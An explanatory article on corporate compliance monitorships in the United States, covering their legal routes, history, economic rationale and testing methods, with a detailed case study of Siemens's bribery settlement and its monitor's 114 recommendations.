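# Compliance monitors and the enforced reform of companies after misconduct

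## What a compliance monitor is and how a company comes to have one

A compliance monitor is an outsider who checks, for a fixed term, whether a company is carrying out the reforms it had to accept after serious misconduct. The company pays the monitor, but the monitor reports to the authority that imposed the reforms, usually a prosecutor's office but sometimes a regulator or a judge. The arrangement, including the monitor's mandate, rights of access and reports, is called a monitorship. Monitorships developed in the United States, where authorities have used them after bribery, accounting fraud, tax fraud, illegal pollution and false health care claims.

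The monitor mostly examines the company's compliance program, meaning the rules, staff, training, controls and reporting lines through which the company tries to prevent and detect violations. Craig Morford, then the acting deputy attorney general, set out the job for the US Department of Justice in the memorandum *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (2008). It limits the monitor to reducing the risk that the same misconduct happens again, which excludes investigating the past or imposing punishment. The company remains responsible for designing its own program, while the monitor evaluates it and recommends changes.

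Most monitors owe their posts to a bargain between a company and prosecutors in which a judge plays little part, although people often picture them as officers of a court. The well-known monitors at Siemens and Volkswagen came with guilty pleas, not with the deferred prosecution agreements that many accounts assume. Part of the confusion comes from secrecy. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, note that monitors' reports rarely become public because of worries about trade secrets. Most of what outsiders know comes from the exceptional cases in which court filings, public audits or lawsuits made details public.

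### Auditors, consultants, examiners and lawyers

Every listed company has a financial auditor, who tests whether its accounts are accurate. A monitor is appointed only after wrongdoing and tests whether the company's conduct meets the terms of a settlement. Management can disregard a consultant's advice, but refusing a monitor's recommendation is riskier. Under the Morford memorandum, the government should be told of any refusal and the company's reasons for it, and prosecutors may consider the refusal when they decide whether the company has met its obligations under the settlement.

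Regulators' examiners, such as bank examiners, do the daily work most similar to a monitor's. But examiners are public employees with an agency's legal powers, and they inspect firms across an industry with no end date. Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, points out that the public can see little of what examiners decide and that courts often cannot review it. The same complaint applies to monitors, who are not even part of the government; Morford defined a monitor as an agent of neither the government nor the company.

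The monitor is also not the company's lawyer. Washington Lawyer (2019) contrasts a monitor with a law firm that management hires to investigate a scandal. The firm examines past conduct and identifies culprits, while a monitor focuses on future conduct. Attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidences out of court, protects the firm's conversations but not the monitor's. Root's *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship* proposed creating a privilege for monitors by statute.

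A person's title doesn't reliably show whether they are a monitor. Under a Department of Justice memorandum on civil settlements, any third party who checks compliance is a monitor, even if they are called a "trustee" or "auditor".

### The legal routes

| Route | Who selects the monitor | Who receives the reports | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) | Company and prosecutors, from a short list | Prosecutors and the company | Prosecutors declare the breach and pursue the charge already on file |
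| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | The same | The same | Prosecutors file charges for the first time |
| Guilty plea with probation | Company and prosecutors under the plea agreement, or the judge | Prosecutors and the company; also the court if the judge ordered the monitor | The judge adds conditions or imposes a new sentence |
| Civil consent decree | Usually the parties, with the judge's approval | The agency that sued, and often the judge | The judge holds the company in contempt |
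| Regulator's order | Usually the company, with the regulator's approval | The regulator and the company | Fines, further proceedings or loss of a license |

In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a charge in court, the company admits the facts and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charge at the end of the term if the company has kept its promises. A judge must approve the delay, but Garrett (2007), in *Structural Reform Prosecution*, found that no judge had yet rejected such an agreement or changed its terms. The Morford memo allowed two ways to select a monitor: the company picks from a pool of at least three candidates, subject to a government veto, or the government names three and the company chooses among them. Khanna and Dickinson (2007), in *The Corporate Monitor*, doubted that the difference mattered much, because they thought the threat of prosecution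 meant that the agency in effect chooses.

Prosecutors also decide alone whether a company has broken the agreement, and the company's own admissions then make conviction nearly certain. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, give the example of Aibel Group, which lost its agreement in 2008 after the department concluded that it had not met its obligations. It pleaded guilty to the original bribery offense, paid $4.2 million and went on probation for two years. An NPA works in much the same way but involves less paperwork. It is a letter in which prosecutors agree not to pursue charges, and they often do not file it with a court. The bank UBS signed one in 2012 over the rigging of the Libor interest rate. In 2015, after further wrongdoing came to light, the department moved to convict UBS for the original conduct.

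A guilty plea differs from both because the company ends up with a conviction. At Siemens and Volkswagen the monitor was a term of the plea agreement, so the two sides negotiated the appointment much as they would have in a DPA. Judges have ordered monitors for only a few companies, including Princess Cruise Lines and Pacific Gas and Electric (which a jury convicted). Those monitors were part of corporate probation, in which a judge supervises a convicted company and can punish it for violating the conditions. Prosecutors may still have a say in who is chosen. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) sets a procedure for when the division recommends a candidate to the court or its probation office.

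A civil consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. Many early examples involved labor unions under the influence of organized crime. Khanna and Dickinson report at least twenty civil racketeering suits between 1982 and 2004, nearly all of which ended with a trustee, monitor or other overseer. The best-known corporate case is WorldCom, the telecommunications company that collapsed in an accounting fraud in 2002. Its monitor at first guarded against looting and the destruction of documents. According to Judge Jed Rakoff, who presided, the role grew with both parties' consent until the monitor was overhauling the company's controls and governance.

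Regulators can also act without a court. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has required monitors in bribery cases where it found that a company's financial controls had failed. In health care, regulators usually use a corporate integrity agreement, a contract under which a company accepts oversight to avoid exclusion from federal health programs. The company hires an outside reviewer to test its claims.

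### From school desegregation to the Morford memorandum

Judges used outside supervisors long before prosecutors did. Khanna and Dickinson trace the monitor back to the masters who assisted the English Court of Chancery in the sixteenth century. A more recent model comes from American civil rights litigation. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, federal judges struggled to enforce their orders and began supervising school districts through long-running decrees, with the help of masters and experts. In the 1970s they extended the method to prisons and public housing. Garrett uses the term "structural reform prosecution" for the corporate version, in which a prosecutor rather than a judge seeks to remake the institution.

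Khanna and Dickinson date the first modern corporate monitor to 1994, when Prudential Securities settled a fraud case through an exchange of letters between its lawyers and federal prosecutors in New York. Such agreements stayed rare, at no more than two a year, until Arthur Andersen collapsed. Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, faced indictment in 2002 for obstructing justice. It refused a deferred prosecution agreement because of the power the terms gave the Justice Department. Its conviction at trial barred it from auditing public companies, and the firm collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

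In January 2003 Larry Thompson, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to weigh a company's cooperation, the quality of its compliance program and the harm a prosecution would do to bystanders. Garrett counted four agreements that year, eight in 2004, ten in 2005 and thirteen in 2006.

Prosecutors had no guidance on how to choose monitors. In 2007 Chris Christie, the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose the firm of John Ashcroft, a former attorney general under whom he had worked, to monitor Zimmer, a medical device maker. *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that there was no bidding or judicial review. The firm was to be paid between $28 million and $52 million for eighteen months, according to *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors; Congress Remains Skeptical* (2008), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

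Morford's memorandum is dated 7 March 2008, four days before Congress questioned Ashcroft about the appointment. Under its nine principles, no single prosecutor could choose a monitor. A committee had to consider the candidates, the deputy attorney general's office had to approve the choice, and the company had to promise not to hire the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ended. The memorandum covered deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements but not guilty pleas. Later policy still builds on it, though according to Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier?*, the Criminal Division has since May 2025 reserved monitors for companies that it cannot expect to reform without outside oversight.

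### What a monitor adds to a fine

Officials give two reasons for settling with a company instead of convicting it. The first comes from the Andersen case. A convicted company can lose its licenses and government contracts, which harms employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. The second is that a settlement can require the company to change, whereas a fine leaves it as it was. Garrett accepted much of this but worried about what else prosecutors might ask for with so little review. In 2003, for example, federal prosecutors had the New York Racing Association agree to install slot machines because state officials wanted the revenue for schools.

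Economists of law ask why a government that wants to deter crime should impose a monitor instead of simply raising the fine. Khanna and Dickinson start from the principle that society should use its cheapest sanction first. A fine transfers money at little social cost, whereas a monitor consumes resources and may push the firm into worse business decisions, since outsiders know less about the business than its managers do. A big enough fine would also lead a firm to hire its own compliance expert. On this view, a monitor is worth its cost mainly when fines cannot be raised far enough, because the firm cannot pay or the necessary sum is politically unacceptable. Repeat offending alone does not justify a monitor, since the earlier fine may just have been too low. Khanna and Dickinson add that a monitor may save the government money, because the company pays for the supervision.

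Arlen and Kahan reject the argument that enforced reform is justified because some firms can't pay a large enough fine. Suppose that good compliance costs a firm *C*, and that a firm without it faces a fine *F* with probability *P*. The firm will comply if *P* × *F* is at least *C*, so the fine must be at least *C*/*P*. As an invented example, suppose compliance costs $10 million. If authorities can punish only firms whose weak compliance led to a crime that they detected, the chance of a fine might be 5 percent, and the fine would have to be $200 million. If they can punish weak compliance itself, the chance might rise to 25 percent, and a fine of $40 million would be enough. A smaller fine can therefore deter a poor firm, but this requires a general regulation that covers every such firm, including those that haven't been caught.

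Arlen and Kahan think a monitor is justified when managers' interests conflict with those of shareholders. Managers may gain from weak policing through bonuses, growth or freedom from scrutiny, while shareholders pay the fine, so raising the fine does little. Arlen and Kahan suggest Volkswagen as a possible case, where top managers may have cared more about running the world's largest carmaker than about catching engineers who cheated on emissions tests. Regulators cannot easily identify such firms in advance, but prosecutors who have just investigated one can. Punishing the managers directly is difficult because responsibility for a weak program is usually spread over many people, some of them abroad. A monitor moves oversight to someone who does not share the managers' interests. Arlen and Kahan therefore see little need for one where managers promptly investigated and reported the crime,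 or where a controlling shareholder keeps managers in check.

Their account of which companies need a monitor is the better one. It implies that if misconduct stems from what managers stand to gain, it should return when the monitor leaves, unless the managers or their incentives have changed. Official practice only partly follows this theory. The Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Policy* for tax cases lists ten factors, several of which concern the state of the compliance program at the time of settlement. Whether senior managers approved or ignored the crime is one of the ten.

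### From settlement to certification

That tax policy also sets dates, so a monitorship under a DPA would run roughly as follows.

- Day 0: the company signs an agreement that states why it needs a monitor, what the monitor will assess and how long the term lasts.
- About 20 business days later: the company proposes three candidates and marks its favorite. It certifies that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years after the end.
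- By day 60: prosecutors have interviewed the candidates and recommended one, a committee has voted, and the deputy attorney general's office has approved the choice.
- First months: the monitor meets the board, learns the business and writes a work plan. Khanna and Dickinson found that disputes start here, over which documents to produce and how far the mandate reaches.
- Rest of the term, commonly one to three years in all: the monitor visits sites, interviews staff, tests the controls and reports. The company adopts each recommendation or explains its refusal.
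- Final months: the monitor decides on certification, the formal statement that the compliance program meets the agreed standard. Prosecutors can extend the term if the company has fallen short.

The accounting firm KPMG signed a deferred prosecution agreement in August 2005 and paid $456 million over tax shelters that had helped wealthy clients evade $2.5 billion in tax. The Justice Department appointed Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, as monitor for three years, with the right to read any employee's email and interview any partner. Prosecutors called the monitorship "comprehensive and effective", and the court dismissed the charge on 2 January 2007, although monitoring continued and prosecutors kept the right to revive the case. When Garrett wrote in 2007, none of Breeden's reports had become public, so outsiders had to rely on the prosecutors' assessment.

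## How a monitor tests whether a company has changed

To test whether a company has reformed, a monitor can check whether a control exists, whether staff use it in their daily work, and whether violations have fallen. A control exists if the company has written the rule, put someone in charge of it and trained the staff. Staff may still ignore the rule, and even a rule they follow may do nothing to stop the misconduct.

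A hypothetical maker of hospital scanners paid bribes through its sales agents, local go-betweens who win orders for a commission. Its settlement requires it to check every agent before paying them. A sales manager must explain in writing why the company needs the agent, and compliance staff must look for ties between the agent's owners and government officials. The contract must describe the agent's work and set a commission in line with local rates.

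The monitor tests whether the control exists by reading the policy, meeting the person in charge of the checks and trying to enter a payment to an unapproved agent. The accounting system blocks the payment, so the company passes this test.

To find out whether staff use the control, the monitor draws 60 of the company's 400 agent files at random. The form is complete in 57 files, or 95 percent of the sample, but only 27 files, or 45 percent, show a check that could have stopped an unsuitable agent. On 20 of the completed forms, the manager pasted in the same stock sentence as the reason for hiring the agent, and in another 10 cases the company paid the agent before anyone did the check.

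Results are harder to establish because bribes are concealed. The monitor can take 200 payments to agents from the year before the reform and 200 from the latest year, and look for proof that the agents did any work. If proof is missing for 18 of the earlier payments and 5 of the later ones, the share of unsupported payments has fallen from 9 percent to 2.5 percent. This suggests improvement, unless sales managers have moved the bribes elsewhere. If the company doubled its discounts to independent distributors over the same period, for example, the distributors could be using the extra money to pay officials, and a monitor who checked only payments to agents would miss it.

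The number of known violations can also mislead, because it depends on both how many occur and how hard the company looks for them. If 100 violations occur in a year and the company detects 10 percent, it records 10. If a reform cuts violations to 60 but raises the detection rate to 30 percent, the company records 18, so the count rises even though violations have fallen.

### The Justice Department's questions

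Prosecutors use a published set of questions, the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), when they decide on charges, penalties and whether a company needs a monitor. They ask whether the compliance program is well designed, has the resources and authority to function, and works in practice. The department's Criminal Division first issued the document in 2017 and last revised it in September 2024 (Good, Dunn and colleagues, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, 2024).

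These questions only partly match existence, use and results. A well-designed program must fit the company's particular risks, which is a higher standard than just having rules. The question about resources and authority is whether staff could use the controls if they wanted to. For example, prosecutors ask whether compliance staff can get the data they need and whether their objections have ever stopped a deal. To judge whether the program works in practice, prosecutors mainly ask whether the company tests its controls, investigates complaints and fixes the problems it finds. At the scanner maker, they would ask whether the agents really did the work, whether the company had ever used its right to inspect the agents' books, and how it avoided rehiring agents it had dismissed.

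The Department of Justice sets no target for the number of violations. It accepts that misconduct can occur under a working compliance program, and it counts early detection in the company's favor. This is sensible because violation counts can be misleading, but it leaves the measurement of results largely to the company. Prosecutors ask how, and how often, the company measures its own success.

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche added to these questions for companies that use AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors should now ask whether a company can use its records to reliably reconstruct what people told an AI system to do and what the system did. Instructing a system to "follow the law" shows that a control exists, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports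 that this does not by itself make a program effective under the new guidance.

### The working cycle

Much of what outsiders know about monitors' methods comes from interviews. For *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, Ford and Hess conducted 20 telephone interviews in the summer of 2008. Almost half were with people who had served as monitors for the Justice Department or the SEC. The rest were with monitors of other kinds of organization, compliance consultants, and regulators in the United States and Canada. No company official involved in a monitorship took part, and some important government agencies declined, so the study mostly shows how monitors see their own work.

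The cycle starts with a risk assessment, in which the monitor identifies the places, customers and payments where misconduct could recur. This exposes rules that don't fit the business. Faro Technologies, which admitted foreign bribery in 2008, regularly did business in China, yet its compliance program and training did not cover foreign bribery. A company can pass this step without changing if the assessment covers only the part of the business where the scandal happened.

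The monitor's written work plan lists the people to interview, the documents to read and the tests to run, so it determines what the monitor can detect later. Three agreements from 2008 that Ford and Hess examined let both the company and the prosecutors comment on the plan. This avoids later disputes, but it also lets the company argue that the plan should be narrower because shareholders are paying. Prosecutors may not know enough about compliance programs to object.

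The monitor next reviews documents, including policies, training records, audit findings and disciplinary files. These show whether controls exist and sometimes, when two records disagree, that staff are ignoring them. This is the easiest step to pass, since a company can write a model policy in a few weeks and change nothing else. Prosecutors call the result a "paper program". A company can also withhold material. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to fix e-book prices, and appointed Michael Bromwich as monitor. Bromwich reported in October 2014 that relations had improved but that Apple was still delaying access to people and documents, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Apple had also limited his team's observation of live training sessions.

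In interviews, the monitor learns whether employees understand a rule and think their managers mean it. Dan Ray, a forensic accountant and former FBI agent who has twice served as a monitor, told the Daily Journal that he met everyone from the chairman of the board to the lowest-ranking sales staff. Some of the monitors Ford and Hess interviewed saw no need to talk to anyone below senior management. This is a serious weakness, because research by Linda Treviño, whom Ford and Hess cite, found that top managers have a rosier view of their company's ethics than lower-level employees do, partly because employees are afraid to give their superiors bad news. Even a monitor who talks to junior staff can be misled if the company coaches them or chooses which ones the monitor meets.

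Site visits let the monitor compare head office's account with what happens in a branch or factory. Ray toured plants on several continents with a team of up to four accountants and lawyers. The companies assigned someone to find the relevant documents and arrange interviews, which saved time but gave them a chance to shape what he saw. Staff who know a visit is coming can also clean up beforehand, as crews did on Carnival's ships. Some monitors made surprise visits to branch offices so that managers could not prepare the staff. Others sat in on meetings to watch decisions being made.

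In transaction testing, the monitor traces a sample of payments, contracts or claims through the company's records to see whether the controls worked. This is usually the best test of whether staff use the controls, because it relies on what they did at the time rather than what they say later. It fails if the company omits accounts from the list the monitor samples, or if the paperwork is complete but false. Health care reviewers have gone furthest in turning such samples into error rates. Agreements seldom specify which methods a monitor must use, but Schnitzer Steel's 2006 agreement required the monitor to inspect documents, observe controls on site, interview people and test the program.

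The first report contains the monitor's findings and recommendations, and the company's response shows how well its managers take criticism. But a company that wants to look cooperative can accept all the recommendations and then carry them out only on paper. Ray let companies see drafts so they could correct factual errors. He said he felt no pressure to soften his advice but that it was a "fine line". At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, the monitor could not show the company a report until prosecutors had received a preliminary version.

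Follow-up reviews, often annual, are meant to catch this. They also catch reforms that fade as the crisis recedes. One of Ford and Hess's interviewees called this fading the greatest obstacle to change. But the company knows when the monitorship is due to end and can maintain the appearance of reform until then. Ford and Hess found that monitorships generally ended on the original date, although agreements commonly allowed extensions. And no one necessarily studied the monitors' reports. According to the Daily Journal, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had lost twelve of them.

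In the last step, the monitor certifies the compliance program, not the conduct of every employee, so a monitor can honestly approve a company where some staff are still breaking the law. Bristol-Myers accepted a monitor in 2005 after its staff used fraud to meet sales and earnings targets. The monitor, former federal judge Frederick Lacey, was willing to confront the company and recommended dismissing the chief executive who had first hired him as an adviser. In his final report in 2007, he praised the company's "outstanding global compliance program", and the agreement expired that June. In September the company agreed to pay more than $515 million over illegal drug marketing and pricing, some of which took place during the monitorship.

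### Culture surveys, hotlines and root causes

The methods above can miss a company's culture, such as whether employees believe managers want them to follow the rules even when that means losing business. Surveys are the usual way to measure this, since they reach far more people than interviews, and they may reveal a branch where staff expect punishment for speaking up. They are most useful when the monitor compares managers' answers with those of their subordinates. A company with a poor culture can still score well if employees doubt the survey is anonymous and give safe answers, or if managers whose bonuses depend on the scores tell staff what to write. The consultants Ford and Hess interviewed recommended combining surveys with focus groups and other methods.

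The number of reports made to a company's anonymous misconduct hotline is easy to misread. Ford and Hess cite a lawyer, later a monitor, who took it as a good sign that a company's staff rarely used the hotline and then only for minor personal matters, but consultants disagreed. Many employees keep quiet about serious wrongdoing because they expect the company to do nothing or fear retaliation, so few reports may mean that staff are honest or that they are frightened. A rise in reports after a reform can be good news, since it may mean that employees have started to trust the system.

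A rise in internal reports of misconduct may mean that misconduct itself is increasing, so the monitor has to look beyond the total. The Department of Justice has prosecutors ask how many reports turn out to be true, how long investigations take and whether some departments or countries report unusually little. It also suggests tracking a report from start to finish. These checks make it harder for a company to raise its total by encouraging trivial complaints.

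In a root-cause analysis, the company works back from the misconduct to the conditions that made it possible. Prosecutors ask which controls failed, where the money came from and who missed earlier warnings. After a shallow analysis, the scanner maker would conclude that managers did not know the rules and order more training. A better analysis might show that managers in some countries could not meet their sales targets without paying officials. In that case, bribery is likely to return in another form unless the targets change. Similarly, Bristol-Myers introduced controls after misconduct in the early 1990s, but staff under pressure to meet targets overrode them.

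A company that wants to avoid change can blame a few employees it has already dismissed. Monitors may find it hard to challenge that explanation when their mandate excludes a separate inquiry into past bribery, as it did in two of the 2008 agreements, with AGA Medical and Willbros. Professional background also affects what people see as the cause of misconduct. In a survey that Ford and Hess cite, compliance chiefs with legal training most often blamed ignorance of the rules, while those with management backgrounds blamed poor leadership and pressure to meet targets.

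### How narrowly monitors read their task

Ford and Hess distinguish four roles for a monitor. An "Advisor" only gives advice, while an "Autocrat" can impose decisions, as Breeden did at WorldCom. Most monitorships fall between these extremes. An "Auditor" checks that the company has made the changes it promised, and an "Associate" also works with managers and directors to find out why the misconduct happened. Ford and Hess think that a company with widespread wrongdoing needs an Associate, but they found that monitors at such companies typically acted as Auditors. These monitors checked for the right policies and procedures without finding out whether the company's culture supported them.

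The wording of the agreements does not explain the difference, since almost none mentioned culture. James Robinson, who monitored the internet company AOL, had to review its controls, training and code of conduct, and he took this as a mandate to examine its "compliance culture". Another monitor with nearly the same duties told Ford and Hess that it was hard even to know what culture meant, and examined only processes and procedures.

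Part of the explanation is that many monitors are former prosecutors, including 23 of the 40 on a list that the Justice Department gave Congress in 2008. Many monitors in the study doubted that compliance professionals had the legal expertise to do the work. The consultants replied that legal expertise helps a monitor write the right policy but not find out whether employees will follow it. Incentives also matter, because none of the parties gains much from a deeper and more expensive inquiry. The company wants a review just thorough enough to satisfy the government, the prosecutor wants to close the case, and the monitor wants a credible report and perhaps another appointment.

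The study included fewer than ten monitors of companies, all volunteers, so it cannot show how common the narrow approach was. The argument about incentives still applies, because it does not depend on the sample. Government supervision seems to have become closer. During Ray's first monitorship, which began in 2005, he rarely heard back about his reports. During his second, which began in 2012, officials commented on his reports and met him several times.

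Monitors also had little chance to learn from one another, since they could not read each other's reports and sometimes competed for appointments. The regulators in the study often passed a monitor's report to their own examiners, who used it to plan later inspections. Prosecutors have no examiners, so once a monitor's term ends, they may not find out whether the reforms lasted unless the company is caught again.

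## Siemens: 114 recommendations and what followed them

Siemens, a German engineering group, has a reputation for reforming under a monitor. In his first year the monitor made 114 recommendations, and he later concluded that Siemens had carried out all of them. Outsiders would normally have to take his word for it, but a news organization sued for his reports and obtained other internal documents, which show what happened to one recommendation about sales to Chinese hospitals.

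### Bribery behind a paper program

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Siemens accepted when it pleaded guilty, describes how the bribery worked. Until February 1999, German law did not forbid bribing foreign officials and let companies deduct the bribes from their taxes. When the law changed, Siemens issued rules against bribery but kept paying bribes. Staff in the telecommunications division filled suitcases with cash at "cash desks" in company offices. The company paid other bribes through slush funds, sham invoices and "business consultants" who passed the money on. Some managers signed payment approvals on removable sticky notes to hide who had authorized them.

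Between March 2001 and 2007, Siemens paid about $1.36 billion in these ways. It intended $805.5 million of that, in whole or in part, as bribes, and the purpose of the rest is unknown. The SEC counted at least 4,283 payments worth $1.4 billion.

Siemens had a compliance program throughout these years, but prosecutors called it a "paper program". In 2005 its central compliance office consisted of six lawyers, who also had to defend the company against investigations. That May the chief compliance officer told senior executives that a German prosecutor thought the program existed only on paper. In July he gave the board's audit committee the same remarks but left out the prosecutor's opinion. Siemens also began requiring compliance officers' approval for contracts with business consultants, but some employees got around the rule by renaming the contracts "agency agreements".

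On 15 December 2008 Siemens pleaded guilty in Washington to violating the accounting rules of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials. It was charged with keeping false books and lacking proper controls, not with paying bribes. Siemens and three subsidiaries paid $450 million in fines, and Siemens gave up $350 million in profits to settle with the SEC. German penalties brought the total to about $1.6 billion.

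### The monitor's count

Siemens had begun to reform before the plea, replacing almost its entire managing board in 2007. At the start of that year, according to Siemens, it had about 60 compliance officers in its business units and regions, most of whom did the work alongside other duties. By 2011 it had 600 full-time compliance positions and a compliance budget of about €100 million, according to the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to remove Siemens AG from the watch list* (2012). From fiscal 2011, managers who received a mid-year warning about compliance failings and did not fix them also lost that year's performance pay.

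The plea agreement required a monitor for up to four years, and Siemens engaged Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister. His team reviewed operations in 20 countries and looked at narrower issues in 19 more, according to *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice*, a 2017 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the lawsuit over his reports. The team read over 51,000 documents, met or interviewed 2,300 employees and spent more than 3,000 auditor days on financial studies and tests.

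Waigel made 114 recommendations in his first report, in October 2009, followed by 29 in the second year and nine in the third. The four-year total was 152, so the last report, in October 2012, made none. Siemens adopted them all. In October 2011 Waigel concluded that the company had "fully implemented" the first 114, and each year he certified that its program was reasonably designed and implemented to detect and prevent bribery. The Justice Department agreed to end the monitorship after the fourth report.

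### Suing for the reports

100Reporters, a nonprofit news organization, asked the Justice Department for the monitorship records in July 2013. The department refused, and 100Reporters sued in 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act. Siemens and Waigel joined the case to oppose the release. Siemens argued that its anti-bribery measures were trade secrets. Waigel had promised the company confidentiality, and he argued that future monitors would lose access if the records were disclosed, according to Courthouse News, a legal news service.

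In 2015 the department released two videos and fewer than 500 pages, many of them partly blacked out, and withheld 4,293 others. Judge Rudolph Contreras then read Waigel's third-year work plan and report in private, and held in *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2018) that the department had hidden too much. Most of the plan he read was a general account of the monitor's activities, although officials had described the work plans as full of business secrets.

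Contreras let the department withhold the chapters evaluating how Siemens had carried out Waigel's earlier recommendations, because the way a company runs its compliance program counts as commercial information. The department also blacked out the text of all 114 recommendations. Outsiders can therefore see Waigel's conclusion that Siemens had completed the recommendations, but they cannot see what he recommended or how he checked that it was done.

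### The review of Chinese resellers

One recommendation became known through Meng-Lin Liu, a former compliance officer in Siemens's Chinese health care business. According to Liu, Waigel asked Siemens to review how it vetted its business partners, especially resellers in deals Siemens could have made directly with the buyer.

Resellers can keep a bribe out of the manufacturer's books. In the scheme Liu described, a state hospital pays a reseller an inflated price for a scanner, the reseller pays Siemens the normal price, and the difference goes to the hospital officials who chose the supplier. Siemens records an ordinary sale. Liu told Knight (2021), in *Pandemic, Prosecutions Aside, Bribery Persists in Chinese Hospitals*, that one department might handle the contract and another the bid, so each could do its job properly without anyone comparing the two prices.

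Siemens's main safeguard was its Business Partner Tool, software that rated each intermediary's corruption risk and set the checks and approvals it needed. But in 2008 the company had excluded the Chinese "import/export companies" that resold its equipment to hospitals. In November 2009, a month after Waigel's first report, Siemens assembled a team to review the exclusion. The team interviewed Liu in December, and he warned that high-risk companies were escaping proper checks.

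The team reported in January 2010 that Siemens was reconsidering the exclusion. According to 100Reporters, the team listed two warning signs: hospitals were choosing a "partner of trust" to buy the equipment for them, and some of the companies serving larger hospitals had once been those hospitals' purchasing departments.

In June 2010 two senior compliance officers signed a memo that kept most of the exclusion. Siemens worked with import/export companies under four arrangements, and the memo exempted three of them from the tool on the ground that the hospital or a dealer, not Siemens, had hired the import/export company. But the January report had treated the hospital's choice of company as a reason for closer scrutiny. In a footnote on one of the exempted arrangements, the officers acknowledged that the import/export company and the hospital might "make other dealings under the table".

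One argument for the exemption is that Siemens has less control over a company that someone else has hired. Tom Fox, a lawyer who specializes in the FCPA, told Knight that the distinction makes no difference and that the manufacturer is liable whoever sells the equipment. The exemption also conflicts with what Siemens wrote in 2013, that every partner acting as an intermediary between the company and a customer had to undergo the risk assessment. Siemens had revised the policy in fiscal 2011, after the memo, but its 2013 description does not mention the Chinese exemptions.

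Waigel's finding was still literally correct, as 100Reporters acknowledges, because he had recommended a review and Siemens had held one. Since he had recommended a review rather than a particular outcome, Siemens could fulfill the recommendation whatever it decided afterward. If Waigel had asked the company to vet every reseller between it and a state hospital, the June memo would have left the recommendation unfulfilled.

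A count of completed recommendations also gives this one the same weight as each of the other 113, although it concerned a likely route for new bribes. A more useful measure would have been the share of hospital sales in China that went through vetted resellers, or the gap between what hospitals paid and what Siemens received. One example cannot show that Siemens carried out the rest as superficially, and the wording comes from a man in dispute with the company. But the memo does show that Siemens could be credited with completing all 114 recommendations while leaving a known risk outside its main control.

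### Liu's warnings and departure

Liu had raised the problem before the review began. In October 2009 he emailed the head of Siemens's Chinese health care business about deals that bypassed the anti-corruption checks. He later compiled a spreadsheet of the differences between what hospitals paid resellers and what Siemens received, and showed it to senior managers and compliance officers. He alleged that over the following months Siemens took away his responsibilities and then fired him.

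In November 2010, after learning that he would lose his job, Liu sent a long statement to Waigel and the compliance department. He wrote that Siemens had approved unqualified distributors over the objections of the responsible compliance officer. It isn't clear whether Waigel received the statement. His team chose China as one of eleven countries for closer monitoring in the third year, but the redactions hide whether it tested the exempted resellers. Waigel told 100Reporters that he could no longer remember the details of the monitorship.

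Siemens disputes that it fired Liu. A spokesman said Liu had signed a "mutual termination agreement", while Klaus Moosmayer, a senior compliance official, said the company had ended Liu's employment over "performance issues". The document in Liu's lawsuit is titled as a notice that his contract would not be renewed.

No court has decided who is right. Liu sued in New York under a US law that protects whistleblowers from retaliation and lost on appeal in August 2014. Lynch (2014), in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG*, wrote for the court that the law did not cover a Taiwanese employee of a German company's Chinese subsidiary when all the events had happened abroad. The judges had to assume for the ruling that Liu's allegations were true, so the decision is not evidence for or against them.

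### What Chinese courts heard

Chinese courts later heard evidence of bribery involving Siemens products, some of it during the monitorship. According to a verdict released in September 2020, a hospital president convicted of taking bribes between 2004 and 2017 testified that a Siemens business manager had offered him ¥2 million (about $300,000) in 2011 to help the company win bids. In another case, a sales representative and a hospital administrator staged a fictitious tender for X-ray machines, and the representative loaded five boxes of cash into the administrator's car. The administrator went to prison for 15 years. Siemens said it learned of the case from a Chinese newspaper in July 2016, according to ICIJ's *German media reveals how Chinese bribes for Siemens products flowed* (2018). Siemens opened an internal investigation and said there was no sign that it had supported the bribe.

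These cases are weaker evidence against Siemens than against the hospital officials. Radiology Business' *Bribes common when vendors sell imaging equipment to Chinese hospitals*, which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, reports that employees of Siemens, General Electric and Philips testified to paying bribes, but that the prosecutions targeted the officials who took them. Chinese authorities investigated Siemens itself in 2014, according to three people who knew of the investigation and are cited in Jourdan and Tham's (2015) *Siemens healthcare unit probed by China regulator for bribery*. The investigation, which does not itself establish guilt, concerned whether the company and its dealers had bribed hospitals to buy disposable supplies for its devices.

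Other cases concern older conduct. A Chinese appeal court upheld the conviction of a China Mobile executive for taking bribes from Siemens between 2002 and 2009, according to Shine's *Verdict in Siemens bribery case*. The case provides little evidence about whether the monitorship worked, because most of that period came before it.

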